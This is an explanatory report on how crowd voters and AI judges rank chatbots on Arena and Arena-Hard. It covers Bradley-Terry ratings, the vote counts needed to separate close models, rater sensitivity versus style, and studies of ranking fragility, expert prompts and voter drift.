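# Crowd Voters and AI Judges at Their Limits: Can Human Preference Still Rank the Strongest Chatbots?

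## How do voters and AI judges rank chatbots, and what is a rater's ceiling?

A chatbot leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI chatbots by the quality of their answers. Some leaderboards use exam questions with known answers. Others use comparisons, in which a rater reads two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns thousands of these choices into a ranking. Comparison suits much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a cover letter or advice on a lease, because these tasks have no answer key. Whether the rater is a person or another AI system, the ranking depends on the rater's ability to tell which answer is better, and that gets harder as the chatbots improve. Someone who could easily spot a broken program in 2023 may be unable to choose between two long programs that both run.

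The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, later became a company called LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *Chatbot Arena* and reported that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the vote count had passed 10 million by June 2026. By then every major AI lab used the site, and its sales of evaluations to labs and companies were running at $100 million a year.

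### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The user writes a prompt, since the site offers no preset ones, and Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. In the design that Chiang and colleagues describe, the user then votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". A user who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better. After the vote, Arena reveals the models' names and picks two new models for the next prompt. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, describes the same sequence. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

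A vote for A or for B is a decisive vote. Voters are fairly free to choose their own criteria. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one grading scheme, and Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors only to decide "which answer best fits your needs". A vote from a user who first runs the query against a real database counts the same as one from a user who glances at both answers and picks the one with the clearer explanation.

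Arena drops conversations that reveal a model's name, and since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users whose voting pattern looks statistically arbitrary, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena had also begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles midway through, and in May 2026 it made a larger change by counting those votes too, according to the same log. Users can skip these battles, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote from them is decisive. The prompts also tend to be longer and harder than in ordinary battles. Votes from late 2026 therefore come from a somewhat different process than votes from 2023, which matters when comparing voters across years.

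### From votes to ratings

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each chatbot a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two numbers. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 10 points gives A an expected 51.4% of wins, a lead of 100 points gives 64.0%, and a lead of 400 points gives 90.9%. Small leads are very small indeed: over 200 battles, a model that is 10 points ahead should win about 103 and lose 97.

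Arena's software chooses the ratings that make all the recorded votes as probable as possible. If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 battles, A is rated 100 points above B. With many models, the software can also compare two that have never been matched, through the opponents they share. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that first ran the site, explains why this method replaced the running Elo score that chess federations use. An Elo score is updated after every game and gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for a chess player whose form changes. A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't change, but its rating still fluctuated under the old method.

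LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls two models' ratings together. If A wins 45 battles out of 100, B wins 25 and 30 end in ties, the decisive votes alone would put A about 102 points ahead, while the half-and-half rule gives about 70. This matters because draws are common. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30 to 40% of the battles in three public Arena datasets are draws. They also had GPT-4.1 grade a sample of 3,000 battles for difficulty. The easiest prompts had a 37% higher risk of a draw, and the most objective prompts a 35% higher risk, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Frequent ties are therefore weak evidence that voters can no longer tell two models apart, since the question was often too easy for either model to get wrong.

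Each rating comes with a confidence interval, the range within which the true value probably lies given the number of votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, samples new and leading models more often than others, and reweights the votes to keep this uneven sampling from biasing the scores. Since November 2025 Arena has also published a rank spread, the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow each model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025. The top ten models in it lie within 63 points of each other, so the first would be expected to beat the tenth in 59% of battles. OpenAI's o3 is fourth by rating, but its interval overlaps so many others that its rank among those ten could be anywhere from second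 to ninth.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which votes were collected. They would be just as narrow if every voter shared the same blind spot.

### An AI judge in the voter's place

Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an AI judge instead, a language model that reads both answers and picks the better one. The standard example of an AI-judged leaderboard is Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. It follows the same steps as a battle on Arena, but machines fill nearly every role that people have there.

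The prompts come from Arena's users, but an AI model chooses among them. Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4-Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They removed prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Every model on the leaderboard answers the same 500 prompts and is compared with the same baseline model, such as an early version of GPT-4. On Arena, both the prompt and the opponent change from battle to battle.

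The judge, for instance GPT-4-Turbo, first writes its own solution to the prompt. It then gives a verdict on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, so a heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. Because judges may favour whichever answer they read first, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. This produces 1,000 verdicts per model for about $20, and the Bradley-Terry model turns them into scores as it does with votes.

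Arena now runs a variant of its own, AutoEval, which gives a new chatbot a provisional score within an hour. Its judge is a reward model, a network trained on millions of Arena users' votes to score how much people would like an answer. AutoEval takes real prompts and pairs of answers from the site, replaces one answer in each pair with the new chatbot's, scores both, and converts the difference into a fractional vote. Those votes go into the same rating calculation as the human votes for all other chatbots. Arena reports that the reward model predicts its users' votes 8 to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5, which struggle to decide when the prompt is hard and both answers are strong.

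Researchers mostly check and correct an AI judge's ranking against Arena's, which comes from human votes. Li and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 93.2% between the two over 20 leading models, where 100% would mean the identical order. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) explicitly treats Arena's votes as the ground truth for its judges, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which studies the choice of the fixed opponent, still uses Arena's human ranking of 22 models as its reference. This is awkward because Li and colleagues acknowledge that prompts as hard as theirs call for expert judgement, and they use an AI judge because experts cost too much, yet they validate that judge against votes from whoever visited the website. If those visitors can't reliably tell which answer to a hard prompt is better, agreement with them is not good evidence that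 the AI judge is right on such prompts.

### A vote as the sum of two pulls

Arena's own corrections suggest a way to make "losing track" precise. When it added the mid-chat battles in 2026, Arena noticed that voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. It added a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the ratings would no longer absorb them. A vote, on this view, responds to the strength of the two models plus whatever else moves the voter. (Arena treats length and formatting the same way in what it calls style control.)

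A stripped-down version needs only two terms:

P(A wins) = σ(a·Δq + w·Δs)

Δq is the difference in quality between answer A and answer B, and Δs is the difference in style, meaning length, formatting and tone. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2. The rater's sensitivity, a, is how strongly their choice responds to a real difference in quality. The style weight, w, is how strongly it responds to style when quality is equal. If w is zero, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, and one unit inside the brackets equals about 174 rating points.

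Quality here means whether an answer is correct and does the job, and style means anything that could change without affecting that. This split is a simplification, because a user in a hurry may reasonably consider a short, well-organised answer better, and for that user part of Δs belongs in Δq.

In this example, answer A is better but plainer (Δq = 1, Δs = −1), and the rater's style weight is 0.3. The table shows what happens as sensitivity falls.

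| Sensitivity a | A's share of votes | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66.8% | +122 |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | +35 |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | −35 |
| 0 | 42.6% | −52 |

A sensitive rater gives A two votes in three despite its plain presentation. When sensitivity falls to a = 0.1, the rater still notices quality a little, but style affects the vote three times as much, so the worse answer wins. The order flips at a = 0.3.

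A rater's ceiling is the level of model strength and prompt difficulty beyond which the rater's sensitivity falls to near zero. Past that level, votes still lean one way if w is not zero and one answer has an edge in style, and collecting more of them makes the problem worse. If w is zero or neither answer has an edge in style, the votes are coin flips, so the errors cancel and the leaderboard shows a tie. In the example with a = 0.1, 100 votes split 45 to 55 give a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 55% for A, which leaves the contest open. The same split gives an interval of 42 to 48% over 1,000 votes and 44 to 46% over 10,000, so the wrong order looks settled.

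By the same reasoning, the success of Arena's reward model on hard prompts doesn't necessarily show that votes there track quality. Voters who follow style are still predictable, perhaps more so than voters who follow quality, and a model trained on millions of their votes will learn their preference for style. It could predict votes very well even on prompts where they carry almost no information about which answer is better.

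Sensitivity is a property of the rater, so the measured gap between the same two models can depend on who judges. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students re-judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, with instructions to fact-check the answers, which took three to five minutes each. Arena's users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of the battles, a lead of about 254 rating points. The students preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%, leads of about 370 and 329 points, and a GPT-4 judge preferred it in 78.8%, a lead of about 228. The sample is small, with an error of about six percentage points either way on the crowd's figure, and style may explain some of the difference. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the crowd's extra disagreement with the students to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, which would lower the crowd's sensitivity, a.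 These were 2023 models, and the crowd still ranked them in the right order by a wide margin.

### What a ceiling would look like in the data

Votes reveal only the sum inside the brackets, not a, Δq or w individually. This makes a ceiling hard to spot, because harder prompts make answers harder to check, which lowers a, but also tend to widen the gap between strong and weak models, which raises Δq. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. The near-tie on films probably has little to do with the judge's limits, since both models can recommend a decent film.

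If rating gaps shrink as prompts get harder, that would be a first sign of a ceiling, but only if another measure shows that the models still differ on those prompts. Without that evidence, the models may just be equally good on them.

Style should also matter more, even if its weight w doesn't rise. If w stays at 0.3 while a drops from 1.0 to 0.1, style goes from a minor influence to the main one. Ratings that correct for style should therefore differ from the raw ratings more on hard prompts than on easy ones.

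The most direct sign that raters have reached their ceiling is that wrong answers win. On prompts with verifiable answers, Δq is known in advance, and the share of votes for the wrong answer shows how far raters' sensitivity has dropped. A share near one half, or above it when the wrong answer is better presented, would be hard to explain without a loss of sensitivity, unless voters cared about something other than correctness.

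Overall ratings can hide this. Arena reports that it classes only 5.5% of its prompts as expert prompts, the toughest that users send, based on their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. Suppose voters had a sensitivity of 0.1 on expert prompts and 1.0 on all others, with the same two answers as in the table. The better model would lose most expert battles but still win 65.6% of all votes, and its overall lead would shrink only from 122 points to 112, too little for a reader of the main leaderboard to notice.

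Arena's voters also need not share one ceiling, because each voter wrote the prompt being judged. A database engineer who asks for a query knows the tables, can run both versions, and may well catch a mistake that a stranger would miss, so harder prompts can come from more competent voters. But people also ask questions because they do not know the answer, and a patient who asks about a drug interaction may be unable to check the reply. By contrast, an AI judge has the same knowledge for every prompt and no information about the user's situation beyond what the prompt contains. On Arena-Hard, the judge also writes its own solution before comparing the two answers, which helps when that solution is right and may mislead it when the prompt is too hard for it.

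## Do voters still tell the strongest models apart, and does it depend on the prompt?

If voters are losing the ability to tell chatbots apart, it should show first among the strongest models, at the top of the leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first at 1527, Gemini 4 Argon was second at 1520, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth at 1501. With a 26-point lead, the first model would be expected to win 53.7% of its battles against the tenth. The fifteenth model was eight points below the tenth.

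The strongest models have scored close together all year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best models of four companies within 25 points of each other in March. In early July the top three scored 1505, 1504 and 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables from a Chinese technology news site. In early September IT之家 listed the top three scores as 1507, 1505 and 1504. Gemini 4 Argon then held a larger lead for a while, scoring 1525 in mid-October, 18 points ahead of second place, according to 杨's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

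Stanford HAI takes the closeness as a sign that the top models' performance is converging, but there are two other possible causes. Arena may have too few votes to measure a real difference, or voters may be so insensitive to quality that a real difference barely affects their choices. If a vote responds to a·Δq + w·Δs, then Δq is near zero when the models are equally good, and a is near zero when voters are insensitive. We can estimate only the product a·Δq from votes, so collecting more of them cannot separate equal quality from insensitive voters, though we can calculate whether Arena has too few votes.

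### How many votes a small lead takes

Suppose model A wins a share ½ + δ of its decisive votes against model B. After n votes, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. By the usual convention, a researcher declares a difference when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. To have an 80% chance of doing so (80% power), the true share has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ = 2.80 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

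n ≈ 1.96/δ²

A 10-point lead means 51.4% wins, so δ is 0.0144 and n is about 9,500.

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of decisive votes | Decisive votes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.4% | 105,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 26 | 53.7% | 1,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes. Ties and "both are bad" votes come on top, since the formula counts decisive votes only.

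These figures are for two models that meet directly, but Arena mostly compares models through shared opponents, which takes more votes. A model with N votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength gets a 95% interval of very roughly ±680/√N points. For Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,255 votes, that gives ±10, the figure IT之家 lists in its digest for late November. To separate two models that are 10 points apart through shared opponents, each needs about 19,000 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 had fewer than 6,000 each, so their exact ranks were still uncertain. If the errors are independent, Carbon's lead over Argon was 7 ± 11 points.

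A shortage of votes is a much weaker explanation for close scores between models that have been on the site longer. In early September, Claude Fable 5 scored 1507 and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 1504, but Fable 5.1 had only 2,906 votes and an interval of ±11. By late November, Fable 5.1 had 22,920 votes and Fable 5 had 45,277, and their scores were 1502 and 1504. The difference was 2 points, give or take about 6. Any voter preference between them on text prompts was therefore at most 8 points, which corresponds to winning 51.2% of battles.

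Yet the two models score differently on Arena's separate web-development board, where visitors judge the pages and apps that models build. IT之家 listed Fable 5.1 at 1762 and Fable 5 at 1629 in the same September week, a 133-point gap that implies Fable 5.1 would win about 68% of the time. Part of the gap may come from running Fable 5.1 at its maximum reasoning effort, although it gained nothing on the text board with the same setting.

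Fable 5.2, the next release, shows the same split. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first of 74 models on its Intelligence Index (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). It was also first on Arena's web-development board, but only eighth on the text board. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it won't be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage lies in difficult, complex or long tasks. Arena heads its text board with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" If most prompts there are everyday ones, the near-ties may largely reflect models that really do perform about equally well on them.

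Voters still show a preference among the top models, however. Argon's 18-point lead over Fable 5.2 in November was about twice its margin of error. Voters consistently lean towards Argon, choosing it in about 52.6% of battles between the two, though the ratings alone can't show whether they are responding to better answers or a more pleasing manner. The preference also varies by topic. In creative writing, Arena ranked Fable 5.2 first at 1525 and Carbon fourth at 1518.

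### When a comparison is simply too small

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the same kind of calculation to votes collected when Arena was still called Chatbot Arena. It uses 90% power instead of 80%, so the formula becomes n ≈ 2.63/δ². Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median pair split about 82 to 18, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But 17.6% of the pairs were closer than 60 to 40, and those need at least 263 votes and often many more. A 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of about 70 rating points. The top ten models of November 2026 are all within 26 points of each other, so every pair among them is closer than 60 to 40, unlike most of Lee's pairs.

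Lee mainly warns against treating an inconclusive comparison as evidence that two models are equally good. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes. Confirming a lead of that size takes about 731 votes, but Lee puts the typical budget at 500 or fewer per pair. A team that stops there and finds no significant difference may have collected too few votes to detect one.

Lee proves that if all kinds of prompts are about equally informative, Arena can't substantially reduce the number of votes it needs by changing its natural mix of prompts. Concentrating votes helps only if a few kinds of prompts carry most of the information, which Lee found to be uncommon in the Arena data. Lee also argues that curated test sets widen the margins between models, but the support for this is mixed. Prompts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, produce less erratic results, but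 the median margin there was 0.285, against 0.321 on Arena.

Lee also looked at BigCodeArena, a site where voters can run the code they are judging. There, 41% of the comparisons were closer than 60 to 40, compared with 14.2% on a site for comparing generated images. Margins can be narrow even when voters can check the answers, because two programs may both work.

### Two votes that changed first place

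In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how few votes, chosen to have the largest effect, would have to be deleted to change the ranking. Because testing every subset of votes is infeasible, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recomputed all the ratings exactly. Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) moved OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

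Both deleted votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost, once to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7b (ranked 45th). In the Bradley-Terry model, a result shifts a rating in proportion to how unexpected it is, so a loss pulls down a model that should win 95% of the time almost twice as hard as one in an even match. When Huang and colleagues showed the two battles to GPT-5.1, it judged both votes atypical of user preferences.

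The deletions are a worst case, picked with full knowledge of the results, and a random loss of two votes would almost never matter. The two GPT-4 versions were also nearly tied, and any ranking is fragile at a near-tie. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games (0.016%) swapped the top two teams, even though there was no doubt about who won each game. The result is a good reason not to care which model leads by a few points, but it doesn't show whether voters can tell the models apart.

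Huang and colleagues also compared human and AI raters, and conclude that neither kind produces systematically more fragile rankings. On Arena data, deleting 9 of 49,938 AI verdicts (0.018%) was enough to change first place. That share is tiny, though larger than for human votes, and for the top three places the AI-judged ranking was the more fragile of the two. On MT-Bench, changing first place took a smaller share of the AI verdicts (40 of 2,400, or 1.7%) than of the human ones (92 of 3,355, or 2.7%).

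MT-Bench's rankings were far more robust than Arena's with either human or AI raters, which Huang and colleagues suggest is due to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. A simpler possible explanation is that MT-Bench covers only six models, so the gaps between their scores may be larger, and Huang and colleagues find that fragility depends on those gaps. All of these data come from models of 2023 and 2024, except for some of the newer specialised leaderboards.

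### Near-copies and the rating formula

The closest neighbours on the leaderboard are often versions of the same model, such as Fable 5 and 5.1, and the Bradley-Terry formula may not suit them. It assumes that a single score for each model determines every head-to-head result, which choice theorists have doubted since the 1960s. For example, someone choosing between two recordings of the same symphony will notice which is better played and choose it fairly reliably. Choosing between either recording and a jazz album is more a matter of taste, so the quality of the playing makes less difference.

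Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether this happens on Arena, using 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier k to the formula, so that the log-odds of a win equal k times the difference in ratings, with k = 1 for unrelated models. The estimated k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. A set of about 136,000 votes from 2025 gave smaller multipliers for versions and sizes, each barely distinguishable from 1 on its own.

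Votes between near-copies were more decisive than the ratings predict, whereas they should have been less decisive if voters simply overlooked subtle differences. But near-copies also tied more often, in 44% of battles against 35% for unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues describe voters as either calling such a pair a tie or choosing clearly. This doesn't show what voters base their choices on, and the effect followed similarity in wording and formatting more closely than similarity in meaning.

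The finding helps a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. A multiplier of 1.37 cuts the decisive votes needed to detect a 10-point rating gap from about 9,500 to about 5,000, although the extra ties offset some of that reduction. The multiplier does little to separate the models at the top of the current leaderboard. Multiplying the 2-point gap between Fable 5 and 5.1 by 1.37 still leaves less than 3 points, and Bakshi and colleagues found that their correction hardly changed the order of the models.

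### Hard prompts in 2024

If everyday prompts make strong models look alike, harder prompts should separate them, provided that voters can judge the answers. Arena first tried this in May 2024 with a new category, described in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024). Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, checked more than a million user prompts against the seven Arena-Hard criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. About 20% of the prompts met at least six criteria and counted as hard. The language model only labelled the prompts, and the ranking within the category still came from the votes of the people who had written them.

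The order of the models changed on hard prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts in general, fell well behind it, and Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama-3-70B-Instruct. This fits the idea that a small model can chat as pleasantly as a large one until the questions get hard, and it shows that voters in 2024 could notice the difference.

The criteria describe the request, though, and the answers to a demanding request may be easy or hard to judge. Three of Li and colleagues' examples meet the same six criteria but differ in this way. One asks for the integral of exp(−x²) over the whole number line, a textbook result that anyone can look up. Another asks for a graphics program with colliding waves of particles, which the user can run and watch. A third asks for a home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce, with the precise amount of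 each ingredient. Someone who needs to ask that probably can't tell whether the amounts are right without growing the lettuce.

The threshold is also out of date. It reflects what a language model rated as demanding in 2024, and a fifth of all prompts met it. Prompts at that level are unlikely to be hard for the models of late 2026, many of which would solve the integral easily.

### Arena Expert

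In November 2025 Arena added a much narrower category, Arena Expert, which covers about one in eighteen of its prompts. Arena describes these as expert-level problems drawn from real work. It selects them for their specificity and depth of reasoning, so it seems to identify experts by their questions rather than their credentials.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* used votes up to 1 December 2025 to compare the two rankings for 139 models rated above 1300. The ratings had style control applied, so they were net of measured differences in length and formatting. For each model, LMArena calculated an "expert advantage", its rating on expert prompts minus its rating on general ones. The most striking pair was Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1:

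| | General prompts | Expert prompts | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |
| Opus 4.5's lead | −5 | +105 | |

Grok and Opus 4.5 were practically tied on general prompts, where Grok's lead was so small that it would take about 38,000 decisive votes to confirm. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 had an expected win rate of 64.7%, which about 90 votes would confirm. Even if only one prompt in eighteen counts as expert, Arena would collect those 90 votes long before it reached 38,000. For this pair, the information that separates the models is concentrated in a small share of prompts, and according to Lee's analysis, that is when concentrating votes is the better approach.

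Ordinary voters on ordinary prompts probably leaned slightly toward Grok, while people asking expert questions leaned strongly toward Opus 4.5. If expert prompts made up 5.5% of all battles and Opus 4.5 won 64.7% of those, Grok must have won slightly more than half of the rest, by something like 11 points, to produce the overall result. The expert prompts therefore probably did more than magnify a lead that the general ranking had diluted.

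LMArena also compared thinking models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with models that answer directly. The 42 thinking models had a median expert advantage of +15 and the 97 others a median of −9, as one would expect if voters on hard prompts reward correct reasoning. But some models don't fit this pattern. Opus 4.5 without thinking had the largest advantage of any model, at +85, while the same model with thinking had about +52. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early thinking model, had −11.

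Some of this is noise. A model with 20,000 votes would have around 1,100 on expert prompts, which by the rough formula above gives its expert rating an interval of about ±20 points. Gemini 3 Pro's advantage of +9 could easily be due to chance. The 33-point difference between the two versions of Opus 4.5 is near the limit of what chance can produce, but the 110-point swing between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 is far beyond it.

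### Wider gaps, and who was voting

LMArena concludes that expert rankings differentiate the best models much better, but the Opus–Grok pair is weak evidence for such a general claim. Two models that tie on one list will usually be further apart on almost any other, even one that is just noisier. A pair picked because it tied on general prompts was therefore likely to look more separated on expert ones.

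The pattern across model families is better evidence. On expert prompts, OpenAI's older GPT-4 family lost between 13 and 39 points and Google's small open Gemma models lost between 33 and 70, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 reasoning models gained between 14 and 35. Since the newer models mostly started out ahead, these shifts widen the leaderboard's overall spread. They also make it unlikely that voters in late 2025 had reached a general limit in telling that period's models apart. If voters could barely distinguish models on the hardest prompts, ratings there should have bunched together, unless some feature of style that the correction missed favoured the same models.

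That is not enough to show that the voters were right. The expert ranking has no answer key, and style control removes the effects of length and formatting but not of a confident tone or an impressive vocabulary. Testing whether people choose the correct answer requires prompts with known answers. A wider rating gap also doesn't mean that voters remained as sensitive to quality. Opus 4.5's 105-point lead equals 0.6 in units of a·Δq, which could come from fully sensitive voters (a = 1) and a quality gap of 0.6, or from voters who had lost three quarters of their sensitivity and a quality gap of 2.4. Harder questions may well have widened the quality gap by more than they reduced voters' sensitivity.

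The bigger difficulty is that Arena Expert has both harder prompts and different voters, because whoever writes a prompt also judges the answers. LMArena's result could therefore mean that the general crowd stopped being able to tell the strongest models apart some time ago, while a small group of specialists still can. Separating the two effects would require showing the same expert prompts and answers to ordinary visitors and checking whether the 105-point gap remains.

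The comparison also stops in December 2025. On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Opus 4.5 54th and Grok 4.1 69th, both in their non-thinking versions. The general ranking now puts them in the same order as the expert prompts did, though more votes, new opponents and the harder mid-chat battles that Arena began counting in 2026 could each have contributed to the change.

Arena's subject boards offer mixed, indirect evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Technical subject matter alone does not separate the leaders. In early September the top three models on the coding board scored 1552, 1552 and 1551, according to IT之家, and the top ten were within 19 points of each other, only slightly more than the 15 on the text board. In late November the top two models in Arena's software and IT category were one point apart after more than three million votes.

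On the web-development board, by contrast, the top ten spanned 172 points in September and 77 in November. IT之家 warns against comparing scores across boards, and 1800 on one is not necessarily better than 1500 on another, but a gap within a board still translates into an expected share of wins. The first model on the November web board should beat the tenth in 61% of battles, against 54% on the text board. Web voters can open the page, press the buttons and see what breaks, so they may be able to tell models apart even when they don't understand the code. The models may also differ more at building websites than at answering questions, and the ratings are consistent with either explanation.

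## Have voters become worse judges as the models improved?

Votes measure only the product of voters' sensitivity and the quality gap between two models, so when models bunch together on the leaderboard, the cause could be less sensitive voters or smaller quality gaps. One way to separate the two is to study pairs of models that never change, because the quality gap in each pair should stay about the same and any change in how people vote has to come from the voters, their prompts or the website. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes on such pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

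Users often complain that a chatbot has become lazier or less clever. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, raises the suspicion that companies are quietly saving on computing power. Sometimes the product does change. Researchers who tested ChatGPT's underlying model in March 2023 and again in June found large differences in its behaviour. But the same answer can also disappoint someone who has come to expect more, so a complaint alone doesn't show whether the model or the user's expectations changed.

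### Following the same two models for months

Chen and colleagues used the battle log that LMSYS published in August 2024 and kept only the models that could not have changed. Of the 129 models in the log, 33 were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, which the vendor publishes as fixed, and 73 had open weights, released once for anyone to download. They dropped the other 23, such as gemini-pro, because the company could put a newer model behind the same name. The remaining 106 models appeared in 2,231 pairs, which accounted for 70% of the votes in the period.

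The main analysis gives each pair its own baseline and estimates how far votes drift from it per month. Because each pair is compared only with itself, a pair of weak models that users often dislike doesn't distort the trend. To see whether individuals changed, Chen and colleagues also gave each voter a baseline, which let them compare each person's later votes with their earlier ones. Finally, they kept only each voter's first recorded vote and compared people who arrived in different months and judged the same pair. The log identifies voters by a scrambled code derived from their network address, which only roughly corresponds to a person, since an office may share one address and someone who votes at home and on a phone may have two.

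### Two ways a voter can change

A vote for A or B is a relative verdict that only requires comparing the two answers. To vote "both are bad", the voter has to judge them against an absolute standard of what is good enough, which Chen and colleagues describe as a threshold, r. The voter rejects both answers if neither's perceived quality reaches r, and otherwise picks the better one.

Suppose two answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10. A voter whose threshold for an acceptable answer is 3 or 5 picks the first, while a voter whose threshold is 7 rejects both. Raising the threshold can turn a vote for the better answer into a rejection, but never into a vote for the worse one. The stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes should therefore stay roughly the same, as long as the battles that drop out resemble the rest.

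If voters are losing the ability to tell answers apart, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should drift towards 50%, whatever happens to rejections. This is because the effect of quality on the vote, a·Δq, shrinks as voters' sensitivity, a, falls. In the study, the stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes, which puts a·Δq at about 0.69 if style is ignored. Halving a would cut the share to about 58.6%, and at a = 0 it would be 50%.

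### More rejections, but the same preferences

| Outcome | Average, whole period | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

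Voters increasingly rejected both answers, and almost all of the extra rejections replaced decisive votes. The changes in ties and in the stronger model's share are too small to distinguish from zero. The rise in rejections also appears without any statistical model. Chen and colleagues found fourteen model pairs with at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average, including for gpt-4-0613 against Claude 2.0, one of the strongest match-ups of 2023.

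Meanwhile, the models on Arena improved so much that by August 2024 the average model had an expected score of 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet the rejection rate across all battles was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so voters' standards had risen roughly as fast as the models improved.

The stronger model's share stayed roughly flat over those seven and a half months of 2024, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of 1.9 points in either direction. A fall of 1.9 points from the 2024 average of 66.5% would mean that voters became about 12% less sensitive, so a much larger loss is unlikely.

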